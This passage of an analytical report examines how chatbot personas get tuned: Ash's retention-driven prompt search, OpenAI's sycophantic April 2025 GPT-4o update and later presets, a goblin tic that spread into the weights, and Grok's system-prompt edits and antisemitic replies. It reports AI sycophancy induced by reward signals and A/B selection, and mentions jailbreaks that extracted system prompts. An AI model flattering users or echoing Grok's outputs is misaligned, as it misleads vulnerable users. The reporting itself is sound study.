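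The interval is probably too narrow. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it treats the fitted bell curve as known, and they call it a mild lower bound on the uncertainty. But the curve's mean is more uncertain than "mild" suggests. Every adjusted gain depends on the estimate that a typical candidate helps by 1.02%. That estimate is an average over 19 noisy measurements and has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points. If the typical candidate actually had no effect ($\mu = 0$), the same formulas would give a total of about +7.7%, with an interval from just below zero to about 17%. The loop probably raised next-day retention, but it is hard to tell from these tests whether it did so by 5% or 15%.

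### How many users a test needs

Chaining weak tests may look careless, but the alternative is expensive. As an illustration, assume that 30% of users return the next day (the published results are all relative changes, so this baseline is invented). A candidate that improves retention by 2% in relative terms raises it to 30.6%, a difference $d$ of 0.006. A common rule of thumb for the number of users per arm, at 5% significance and 80% power, is

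$$n \approx \frac{16\,p\,(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.30 \times 0.70}{0.006^2} \approx 93{,}000.$$

Power is the chance that a test detects a real effect. Testing one candidate against the incumbent would take two arms of about 93,000 people each, or about 186,000 in total. Even the sample of Ash users in *Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental Health Chatbot Users* (Wolfe, Su and colleagues, 2026) would have been too small.

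At the same assumed baseline, the average standard error in the Ash tests corresponds to only about 5,000 users per arm. A test of that size would detect a true 2% gain about one time in ten. The company chose to make many quick changes on uncertain evidence rather than wait months for one clear result. If a typical candidate prompt is slightly better than the current one, the gains add up, but nobody can tell afterwards which changes helped.

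### What the gates kept out

The retention measure never saw the most worrying candidate of the eight cycles as a problem. In cycle 4, one arm had an instruction about "Conversational brevity". An automated check of the chatbot's messages produced these rates:

| Cycle-4 arm | Safety violations | Sycophantic messages |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 0.018% | 2.72% |
| Conversational brevity | 0.010% | 13.78% |
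| Affirm what is | 0.025% | 2.16% |
| Depth pacing and jargon ban (promoted) | 0.014% | 2.41% |

The gate excluded the brevity prompt, which made Ash sycophantic five times as often. Zhu and colleagues call the prompt's retention result "acceptable" but give no figure, so we don't know whether it would have won without the gate.

They don't explain why shorter replies became more flattering. Perhaps a short reply to someone in distress has room for validation and little else. The effect would have been hard to predict from the prompt's text. The clinical experts had read the prompt and approved it, and it had the lowest rate of safety violations of the four. The arm called "Affirm what is" sounds much more likely to produce flattery, yet it was the least sycophantic. These results are a good reason to measure what a prompt does as well as read it.

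However, the company scored the messages only after the arm was running. The gate prevented the sycophantic version from being rolled out to all users of the mental-health chatbot, but some had already been talking to it.

It also covers only what the automated check tests for. The published gates don't check for emotional dependence, for instance, which a loop built on return visits might encourage. Safety violations here mean things such as unsafe planning with a suicidal user, an unrequested diagnosis or a false claim to credentials. Across the eight cycles, they stayed at or below 0.04% of messages in the promoted arms, while sycophancy stayed between about 1.6% and 2.7%. The comparison is always with the current incumbent, which earlier rounds have shaped.

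### What the search promoted

Several of the published excerpts from Ash's prompt after eight cycles restrain the chatbot. One reads, "Let the user lead the depth - always." Another forbids Ash to reframe what users say as something deeper, and lists phrases to avoid, such as those that begin with "Underneath" or "Part of you". If a user complains that the dog keeps peeing on the floor, Ash should keep talking about the dog and not suggest that the user's real frustration is about control over their life.

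Under another directive, when users say they don't want to talk about something, Ash must acknowledge this without asking another probing question in the same message. This rule came from a search for prompts that improve retention, whereas Juno's prompt gained a closing question.

This is evidence that selecting for retention can favour restraint. Restraint probably helped because the earlier Ash's habit of amateur psychoanalysis had annoyed users and driven them away. Cycle 5 also supports this, since the change called "Honest over agreeable" had one of the two clearest gains. But a retention metric helps remove only the faults that users dislike, and the brevity arm suggests that the search can also produce faults that users enjoy.

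The excerpts are also a selection, covering depth, boundaries and practical help. They don't include the wording behind "Active identity construction", the change with the largest measured gain, and the name could mean several quite different things. The test can't show which directives produced the gains, because each arm used a whole prompt.

### Retention as a stand-in for getting better

Zhu and colleagues concede that retention is only a proxy for clinical improvement, but they give several reasons for using it. Retention is logged automatically, whereas questionnaires burden users, and the people who stop answering them differ from those who continue. Nobody can measure a long-term clinical effect until enough users come back, and the company's main constraint at present is getting people to use the product at all. They also argue that more engagement with Ash is associated with more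 improvement.

For this last claim they cite Wolfe and colleagues, who sorted Ash's users by their pattern of use. A model estimated scores on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, for 23,813 of them. The heaviest users improved by 0.54 standard deviations and those who dropped out early by 0.13. But the study had no experiment that made some users engage more, so the difference could arise if people who are recovering find it easier to keep up a routine, or if motivated people both use the app more and recover faster. Wolfe and colleagues also caution against treating session counts as a primary measure of engagement, which makes their study an awkward defence of counting return visits.

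A second study by people connected to the company, *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026), followed 1,284 new users of Ash for four weeks. Life satisfaction, relationships, sleep and the number of days on which people left the house all improved slightly (by 0.14 to 0.26 standard deviations). The number of days on which people used Ash predicted their final scores, after adjusting for their starting scores, but the number of messages they sent did not.

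This favours retention over measures of volume, and Van Swearingen and colleagues conclude that encouraging users to return regularly may be better than encouraging long conversations. But the effect is small. Active days explained at most 1.15% of the remaining variation in any of these outcomes. Ten more active days in the month went with a life satisfaction score 0.27 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. There was no control group, so the improvement may have happened anyway. The sample included only people who completed a questionnaire inside the app after four weeks, which left out nearly everyone who had quit. Because of worries about sycophancy, the researchers also checked whether users came to think more highly of their own special abilities, and found that they did not.

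Even a strong correlation would not show that a winning prompt helps users, because these studies compare people who chose to use Ash more with people who chose to use it less. A prompt edit that wins an A/B test brings back users who would otherwise have stayed away, and they may benefit more, less or not at all. Measuring that benefit would require comparing symptoms between the arms of a prompt test. Symptoms change too slowly for a 48-hour test, and Zhu and colleagues would instead check them for the system as a whole. A longer test could still randomize users between the first prompt and the eighth for a couple of months and then compare their symptoms.

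### The missing comparison

The company never tested the first prompt directly against the last one, because its policy forbids keeping live users on a prompt that it strongly believes to be worse. The total of +13.2% therefore combines the results of seven short comparisons.

The ethical reason is understandable in a mental-health product, but the belief that the old prompt is worse rests on the estimates that a holdout would check. The policy is also hard to reconcile with how the loop works. The company's fitted bell curve implies that about three in ten candidates were truly worse than the incumbent, and each of them went to live users for two days. A direct test of the first prompt against the last could have been just as short. If it were as precise as the average cycle, a 13% gain would be more than four standard errors, so one test would have been enough to detect it.

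That test would also show whether the gains last. The company measured each edit when it was new, and chaining the results means assuming that each edit kept working after later ones were added. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that gains may also fade because users change over time, partly in response to the prompt. They leave open whether a long-running loop settles down, oscillates or needs a fresh start. Their safeguard is to collect new conversations in every cycle. This keeps the search up to date with Ash's current users, but people who disliked earlier changes and left no longer contribute conversations.

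They also think the search can only refine behaviours already present in the conversations, and that experts must supply any new direction. This limits each cycle more than the search as a whole, because every cycle starts from what the last one produced.

It is unclear how much the agents' diagnosis contributed. On three benchmarks, the full method scored 86.5%, 76.5% and 79.2%. A much simpler method, in which a model rewrites the prompt from a summary of its errors, scored 85.5%, 77.5% and 78.0%. The Ash tests did not compare the two methods. A company without the agents might do nearly as well with plain rewriting and the same A/B tests.

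### Searching with one number per prompt

Ash's agents can read conversations to find out what went wrong. Lin and colleagues at Meta developed ReElicit for operators who have only a single score for each prompt they have tried. It uses Bayesian optimization, a technique for finding good settings when only a few trials are practical. The optimizer keeps a statistical model that predicts the score for different settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries settings with a high predicted score or high uncertainty.

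The technique works best with a handful of numerical dials, and a prompt has none. ReElicit gets a language model to invent them:

1. The language model looks at the prompts tried so far and their scores, and proposes features that might matter, such as how strictly a prompt controls the format of answers.
2. It rates every prompt from 0 to 1 on each feature, this time without seeing the scores.
3. A Gaussian process, a model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty, learns to predict the score from the ratings.
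4. The optimizer picks promising new combinations of ratings.
5. The language model writes prompts to match them, checks their ratings and revises them to close the gap.

The operator tests the new prompts, and the process begins again with a fresh look at the features. A theorem describes what can go wrong. If $f$ is the true score, $x^*$ the best possible prompt and $x$ the one the search found, then under certain assumptions

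$$f(x^*) - f(x) \le \varepsilon + 2BL\eta.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is how far the search fell short within its own features, and $\eta$ is how far those features are from ideal ones. $B$ and $L$ limit how sharply the score can change as the features change. Nobody can measure $\eta$ in practice, so the theorem mostly explains why better features help.

Lin's team tested ReElicit on ten benchmark tasks, with 30 prompts per run in six batches of five. It was best or statistically tied for best on all ten, and it matched or beat its rivals in 81% of pairings, compared with 58% for the runner-up. On a logic task it reached 76.8%, compared with 71.9% for the best rival, but on a broad knowledge test its average was slightly below that of simply sampling prompts.

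Lin and colleagues state that they deployed no optimized prompt to users. Optimizing a prompt against a benchmark is much easier, because a fixed set of questions gives nearly the same score each time, whereas the noise in Ash's tests was larger than the differences between prompts. If the method worked on live traffic, six batches at 48 hours each would take 12 days. Lin and colleagues also warn that such a search could over-optimize a badly chosen metric and weaken safety or privacy where nobody is measuring them, and they recommend testing for this.

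### Other searches and live tests

Published studies more often describe parts of Ash's loop than the whole loop. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a live experiment on Agnes AI, a chatbot platform based in Singapore. The experiment randomly gave 9,586 new users either a warm, engaging persona or a concise, neutral one for 18 days, using the same model for both. The warm persona raised the number of exchanges by 24.2% and the number of sessions by 8.1%. Among people who had first come to socialize, it raised the number of later sessions by 49.4%.

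Those effects are much larger than the effect of a typical step on Ash, as expected when the whole persona changes. The experiment compared two versions once and did not build on the winner. In their first session, people who came to socialize chatted more without producing significantly more files or completing more goals. Li and colleagues point out that the most engaging persona is not always the most valuable one.

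Meta has published a method for repeatedly improving chatbots through tests on live users, but the method retrains the model. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company improved the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It also compares the process to climbing a landscape, where height is engagement. Seven of the eight models released between July 2024 and April 2025 beat the baseline in week-long A/B tests, by up to 19.4% on depth of engagement. Ash's record looks similar, but Meta's took most of a year, while eight 48-hour tests add up to 16 days.

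Other companies search for prompts automatically without using live users to choose between them. *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses* (Jumani and Meyerzon, 2026) describes how Dropbox replays old internal chats with each new prompt and has language models grade the answers, after calibrating them against human ratings. It reports 26% fewer incomplete answers. *Reproducible Evaluation as the Substrate for Safe Prompt Compression in Production Agents* (Vashisht, Hu and Yang, 2026) describes a similar offline search at DoorDash, which shortened an agent's prompts by 3.5% to 7.6% and rejected versions whose answers were less correct. Such a search can still go wrong if the graders judge answers poorly, but it doesn't reward a chatbot for getting people to come back.

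Automatic prompt search of any kind still seems to be unusual. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 9% of 53 deployed systems used a prompt optimizer, while people wrote the prompts for 79%, often with a language model's help. The survey covered agents that carry out tasks, so it is weak evidence about companion apps or general chatbots, and a company that tunes its persona on retention doesn't have to disclose it.

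## ChatGPT's sycophantic update and its personality presets

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI had launched the update largely because users liked it in an A/B test. The update consisted of newly trained weights, but OpenAI first tried to fix the problem with a new system prompt. It then gave users more control over ChatGPT's persona through a menu of presets. Training for one of those presets later changed how the model wrote for everyone.

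### How the update won its test

In its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of memory. The update also added a training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but OpenAI concedes that such feedback can favour agreeable replies.

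The effect of such a signal depends on how much it counts beside the others, and OpenAI doesn't give those proportions. As a simplified illustration, take a main signal $r_m$, a thumbs signal $r_t$ and a share $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$R(y) = w\,r_m(y) + (1-w)\,r_t(y).$$

Suppose a user describes a poor business plan. The main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores the honest reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. At $w = 0.6$, the honest reply has the higher combined score, 0.68 to 0.66. At $w = 0.5$, the flattering reply does, 0.70 to 0.65. Two changes that each lower $w$ from 0.7 to 0.6 would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would lower it to 0.5, and training would favor the flattering reply. OpenAI's early assessment was similar. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had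 been holding sycophancy in check".

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that the thumbs signal was too easy to exploit. Most training of this type compares two replies to the same message, whereas a click rates only one. He also wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. He quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the message also rates the answer, as happens with every click in ChatGPT.

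It is unclear how new this use of clicks was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on the post-mortem, Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the thumbs data this way for the first time. But OpenAI, in its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described learning from thumbs data as part of how it normally teaches its models.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, gives the fullest account of the testing. It reports that engineers made many versions of the update, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and A/B tested these on some users. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were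 more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's post-mortem doesn't mention HH or give any results, but it lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, along with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences.

The company also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, which it calls a vibe check. OpenAI writes that some of these testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. However, a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the newspaper that the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts may both be true if the team never formally objected. But if the newspaper's sources are right, OpenAI overruled a specific and correct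 diagnosis, which is worse than ignoring vague unease.

OpenAI says it launched the update because of positive signals from users who had tried it. The launch therefore met all three conditions for selection on users. OpenAI trained the model to earn thumbs-ups and then counted users' thumbs ratings in the test. User reactions therefore counted twice, as retention did on Ash. Such a test cannot catch a model that has learned to win approval by flattery. The loop on Ash included a sycophancy check, but OpenAI's launch evaluations did not.

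Lambert attributes the flattery to an error in training and evaluation, and rejects the theory that OpenAI wanted a flattering chatbot and retreated only because of the outcry. He reports that leading people who train model behaviour at several laboratories are not thinking about user retention at all. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for ChatGPT's product team. Both claims can be true because they concern different people. The trainers may never have aimed at retention, but OpenAI still chose a version that did well on it.

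### Five days in April

The two OpenAI posts, the release notes and the newspaper account give this sequence for 2025:

- Thursday, 24 April: OpenAI began rolling out the update.
- Friday, 25 April: The rollout finished. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* described "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive in guiding conversations.
- Saturday and Sunday, 26 and 27 April: Staff monitored feedback as users complained. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt.
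- Monday, 28 April: OpenAI began restoring the previous weights, while staff met to work out what had gone wrong.
- Tuesday, 29 April: OpenAI announced in the release notes that it had reverted the update.
- Friday, 2 May: OpenAI published its post-mortem.

OpenAI released the prompt edit on the same day it concluded that something was wrong, before the meeting about the cause. The rollback took about 24 hours, even though the old weights already existed, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable during the switch. Training a corrected model would presumably have taken much longer, since the previous GPT-4o update had come out on 27 March, four weeks earlier. OpenAI says the prompt edit was meant to "mitigate much of the negative impact", but it has given no measurement of how well the edit worked.

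The rollback may still have left ChatGPT too sycophantic, because it restored the March version, called GG internally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among these. They report that OpenAI kept GG because going further back would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI had also judged its April candidates against GG, so the comparison may have understated how sycophantic they were.

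### Weights and prompt together

OpenAI didn't publish the two system prompts, but users obtained parts of them by tricking ChatGPT into repeating its instructions. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, printed lines that a well-known jailbreaker had saved from before and after the fix. The older prompt included the instruction "Try to match the user’s vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking" and a request for "genuine curiosity". The replacement read "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user. Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery."

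The older "vibe" line briefly seemed to be the cause. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the company had launched with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had now found an "antidote". He said the fix had gone out the night before, so he was presumably writing on Monday, when his colleagues were still looking for the cause. Willison later added that OpenAI said the "vibe" line had not caused the problem, and that other observers had seen it in the prompt long before April. OpenAI's denial at least implies that the leaked line was genuine.

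The post-mortem blames the training and mentions the system prompt only as a remedy. That the new prompt helped is no evidence that the old one did the damage, because an added instruction can also suppress a habit that comes from the weights, as OpenAI's line about goblins did in Codex. To separate the two causes, somebody would have to measure sycophancy under each combination of weights and prompt. OpenAI may have run all four on live users, one after another:

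| | March weights | April weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the "vibe" line | Probably before 24 April | 24 to 27 April |
| Prompt with the line against flattery | Possibly after the rollback | 27 to 29 April |

If the "vibe" line was there before 24 April, the sudden change in ChatGPT's behaviour came from the new weights or from another line in the prompt. The leaked excerpts can't rule out other lines, and McLaughlin was referring to the whole message. OpenAI published no sycophancy rates for any of the four combinations.

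Even with those rates, there might be no correct way to divide the blame. For example, the "vibe" line might have little effect on the March model, and the April model might be only mildly flattering without it, but the two together might produce extreme flattery because the April training made the model more eager to please and the line was an instruction to imitate the user. Most of the effect would then come from the combination. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI found that it made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

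The leak led Willison to call on OpenAI to publish its system prompts, as Anthropic does. Lambert would rather have a public specification of intended behaviour. He quotes Amanda Askell of Anthropic on how prompts are developed: "You write down tests and find a system prompt that passes them." On that view, a published prompt leaves out the tests it was chosen to pass. The April case supports Lambert to some extent, because readers who had the wording still drew the wrong conclusion from it.

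### From one default to a menu

In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI wrote that no single default could suit all of the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, and that users would be able to choose among several default personalities. It had already offered a sarcastic persona called Monday for the month of April 2025. Later changes are listed below, with the reasons OpenAI gave in its release notes or announcements.

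| Date | Change | OpenAI's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Four presets: Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd | Choice of style |
| 15 August 2025 | Warmer default for GPT-5 | Users found GPT-5 too reserved and professional |
| 12 November 2025 | Professional, Candid and Quirky added, with GPT-5.1 | What OpenAI had learned about how people steer the model |
| 19 December 2025 | Settings for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists | Finer control |
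| 22 January 2026 | New system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality | Smoother, more natural exchanges |
| 3 March 2026 | Fewer caveats and dead ends, with GPT-5.3 Instant | User feedback |
| 16 March 2026 | Fewer teaser phrases, such as "You’ll never believe…" | Better tone in follow-ups |
| 17 March 2026 | Nerdy preset retired | Fewer options and better replies |

OpenAI released the first presets on the same day as GPT-5, so they were not a response to complaints about the model. Many users then complained that they missed the friendlier GPT-4o. Within five days, OpenAI had made GPT-4o available again to paying users, and three days later it made GPT-5's default personality warmer, with small acknowledgements such as "Good question". This time, the company tested for sycophancy and reported no increase over GPT-5's earlier personality. The August change is a clear case of choosing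 a personality in response to complaints, which in April had been about too much warmth.

The November presets were partly old ones renamed. OpenAI had described Listener as reflecting the user's thoughts back "with calm clarity and light wit", and its help page now uses the same words for Friendly. Robot also seems to have become Efficient. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) traces December's settings to the outcry over GPT-5. That is plausible, but OpenAI had already said in November that it was experimenting with such controls.

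The January 2026 entry is headed "5.2 Personality System Prompt Update". In most entries about tone, OpenAI doesn't specify whether it edited a system prompt or retrained a model. OpenAI wanted the default to be more conversational and better at adapting its tone, much like the leaked 2025 instruction to adapt to the user. Nineteen days later, it updated GPT-5.2 Instant again to make replies "more measured and grounded in tone". This update also reached developers who use the model in their own products, so it was probably a change to the model. OpenAI doesn't say whether this update was meant to correct the first.

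The teaser phrases that OpenAI reduced in March 2026 work much like Juno's closing question, since they give the user a reason to send another message. OpenAI doesn't explain how they got into the replies. They could have come from a loop that rewarded longer conversations or from imitation of web writing. The phrases probably prolonged conversations, so an operator maximizing engagement alone would not have reduced them.

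OpenAI's clearest description of continuous tuning on users concerns how long ChatGPT's reasoning models work on a problem before answering. OpenAI says it periodically adjusts the default length through "ongoing experiments" on quality and speed. In January 2026, it shortened the default after observing that users preferred faster replies. It also mistakenly shortened the Extended setting, which users pick when they want more reasoning, and took until 4 February to restore it. The company has not described its persona edits this way.

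OpenAI kept adjusting the default style in later updates. In May 2026, it promised fewer unnecessary follow-up questions and emojis, and then fewer bullet-heavy replies. In June, it promised less templated formatting. The release notes up to the end of October 2026 list no new presets.

### How a preset works, and how one spread

OpenAI itself published an abridged version of the Nerdy preset's system prompt. Besides the line about a playful mentor, it included the instruction "You must undercut pretension through playful use of language." Since November 2025, switching presets has affected existing chats as well as new ones, so ChatGPT's tone can change partway through a conversation.

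OpenAI treats a preset as only a matter of style, which doesn't carry over into things users ask ChatGPT to write, such as emails or code. But the company's own examples show that style is hard to separate from substance. Asked whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket, ChatGPT answers "not really" in the Candid style, "Possible but limited" in the Efficient style and "Technically… maybe" by default. Such differences would matter more if a user asked whether to leave a job. The experiments with warm system prompts on open models also showed that a kinder tone can come with more errors.

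OpenAI also trains its models to follow presets, and it sometimes plans to move a behaviour from the prompt into the weights. The study mode it launched in July 2025, in which ChatGPT guides students with questions, ran on custom system instructions. The company said it would train the behaviour into its main models once it had learned what works best "through iteration and user feedback". Under this plan, the prompt is a prototype, and users' reactions to it determine which behaviour is trained into the weights. The release notes don't record whether OpenAI carried out the plan.

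OpenAI accidentally trained a trait of the Nerdy preset into the model's weights. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the chatbot's replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the word "goblin" asked for it to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI didn't find this alarming at the time.

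With GPT-5.4, the creatures became more frequent still, and OpenAI looked at where they occurred. The Nerdy preset produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. The rate per reply was therefore far higher than elsewhere:

$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78.$$

A playful prompt could explain some of that difference, but not why the habit kept growing from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore compared replies to the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for Nerdy style tended to score the replies with those words higher. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet as training went on, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without the prompt as in replies with it.

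OpenAI thinks the habit then fed on itself. Training rewarded playful replies, and some of these contained goblins, so the model wrote more of them. Some of its replies became example answers for the next round of supervised fine-tuning, which made the model still more likely to use the word. The company found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

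The goblin habit began with the Nerdy preset, which was used in one reply out of 40. OpenAI retired the preset in March 2026, which reduced mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's replies. It also removed the faulty reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy preset.

OpenAI designed the reward itself, and users' reactions mainly helped to expose the fault, so this was not selection on users. It does show that a preset may affect people who did not choose it. Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to count. If OpenAI rewards a friendly preset for warmth in the same way, extra agreeableness could also spread, and nobody could find it by searching for a word. The company has not reported such a case.

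### Whether a menu returns control to users

Presets can serve people who want different things from ChatGPT. The Independent's *OpenAI launches ‘Quirky’ new personality for ChatGPT* quotes Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, who argued that one perfect experience for everyone would be impossible because some users want direct and neutral replies while others want empathy. Users who pick a preset know they have changed the style and can change it back, whereas in April 2025 OpenAI changed the persona for everyone and announced it only as a subtle improvement. A bad preset also affects far fewer people than a bad default. Not all the presets are comforting; one is blunt, one is sarcastic and one skips pleasantries. In July 2026, OpenAI gave paying users more room to write their own rules by raising the limit on custom instructions from 1,500 to 5,000 characters.

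A weakness in Simo's argument is that a preset stays the same across conversations unless the user remembers to change it, while the same person may want sympathy after a bad day and blunt criticism of a contract the next morning. Simo partly concedes this, writing that most people need both directness and empathy and don't want "split personalities".

The more serious worry is that people will choose flattery when they can. Users liked HH in the A/B test, and many wanted GPT-4o back when GPT-5 proved less validating. The second choice was deliberate, since paying users asked for GPT-4o by name months after the public controversy about its sycophancy. They could keep using it until OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. But it's unclear from this episode whether they missed GPT-4o's warmth or being told that their bad ideas were good.

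The people most at risk may also be among the most likely to choose the warmest setting. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. They also report that OpenAI sampled conversations after releasing GPT-5 and saw signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15% of users, which would be about 1.2 million people out of 800 million weekly users. A warmer style that most users find pleasant could still harm some of those who choose it.

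OpenAI also has commercial reasons to offer the choice. Four employees said that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and wrote that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI released the enlarged set of presets in November. The timing doesn't prove that the memo led to the presets, especially since OpenAI had already promised a choice of personalities in April.

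An operator can also learn from a menu which styles users want. OpenAI said that the November presets reflected "what we’ve learned about how people naturally steer the model". This suggests that it studied what users ask for in their instructions or chats and turned common requests into presets. If so, the additions meet the conditions for selection on users, though OpenAI published no supporting figures. In the release notes, OpenAI does not say that it also moves the default towards the most popular presets.

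The default persona probably matters more than the other presets, because users of most software rarely change their settings, and OpenAI chooses the persona for those who don't. It is hard to say how many ChatGPT users keep the default, since OpenAI's account of the goblins gives a share of replies for only one preset, Nerdy, at 2.5%. Users who pick a preset see a description of its style but no figures on how often it agrees with a user who is wrong. OpenAI could measure this with the sycophancy tests it already ran on the default in August 2025, and could show the result next to each preset and warmth setting.

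## Grok's published prompt changes

OpenAI's release notes describe changes in ChatGPT's tone but rarely give the text behind them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began publishing the system prompts of its chatbot Grok in May 2025, so outsiders can compare many of its edits with Grok's posts and with complaints Musk had just made. (SpaceX bought xAI in 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI, and in October Musk agreed to rename it again, to SpaceXSI, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk backs SpaceXSI rebrand as Trump pushes ‘SI’ over ‘AI’* (2026).) Most of the known edits followed Musk's stated views or a public outcry, and no published evidence links any of them to a test on users.

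Grok answers people privately in an app and on a website. It also answers publicly on X, Musk's social network, where users tag it under a post to ask whether the post is accurate. People tend to notice bad edits to the public version's prompt within hours, because anyone can read the replies.

### Two unauthorized edits

In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X, had it display its reasoning, and found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, wrote that an employee had added the line because they thought it would help, and that xAI removed it as soon as users pointed it out. He said Musk had not been involved.

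The second, more conspicuous case began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, when someone edited the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, animals or taxes. There is no evidence of such a genocide. The replies stopped within a few hours, but xAI took more than a day to explain them, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

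xAI said the edit had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, but it did not disclose the wording or who wrote it. Grok told users that its prompt said to "accept the narrative of ‘white genocide’ in South Africa as real", and *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* cautions that a chatbot is not a reliable source on this. In one typical reply, Grok called the claim "highly debated" and mentioned a South African court ruling that had rejected it. If the instruction did read as Grok reported, it changed the subject of the replies more thoroughly than their position.

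xAI promised several remedies. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the main one, which was to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code and keep a record of every version. The public could then review each change and comment on it. xAI also promised checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team that would watch Grok's answers around the clock. It already had a review process, which the person behind the May edit got around, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. Only the new checks could have prevented a repeat, and xAI gave no details of them. Publication and monitoring help people notice a bad edit after it has gone live.

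### The "politically incorrect" line

The company approved the next important edit. In June 2025, Grok said that violence by right-wing Americans tends to be more deadly, a claim that several studies support. A user on X objected that this was too progressive. Musk agreed, accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. On 21 June he asked X users to post politically incorrect but true statements for use in training, and on 4 July he said that Grok had improved "significantly".

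Around the weekend of 5–6 July 2025, xAI added two instructions to Grok's published prompt. Grok was to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that informs people about AI, considered this more aggressive than the prompt of two months earlier, in which xAI had only warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), Hansen dates the change to Monday, 7 July. Other accounts date it to the weekend, and the New York Times later tested a version dated 6 July.

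### What happened on 7 and 8 July

On 8 July, Grok posted a stream of antisemitic replies on X, naming Hitler as the best person to deal with "anti-white hate" and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched off the replies that day and published an explanation late on 11 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the explanation at length.

xAI blamed an update to an "upstream code path", presumably part of the software that assembles Grok's input, rather than the newly published lines. It said the update, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, brought back old instructions that were no longer meant to be in use, and was live for 16 hours. It therefore ended at about 3 p.m. on 8 July, or 6 p.m. in New York, when, according to Czopek, Grok began to call its earlier posts an error.

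xAI says it found the responsible lines through ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour goes away. It named three:

- The first described Grok as blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- The second told it to pick up the tone and language of a post and mirror them in its answer.
- The third told it to answer as a person would, "keep it engaging" and avoid restating what the post had already said.

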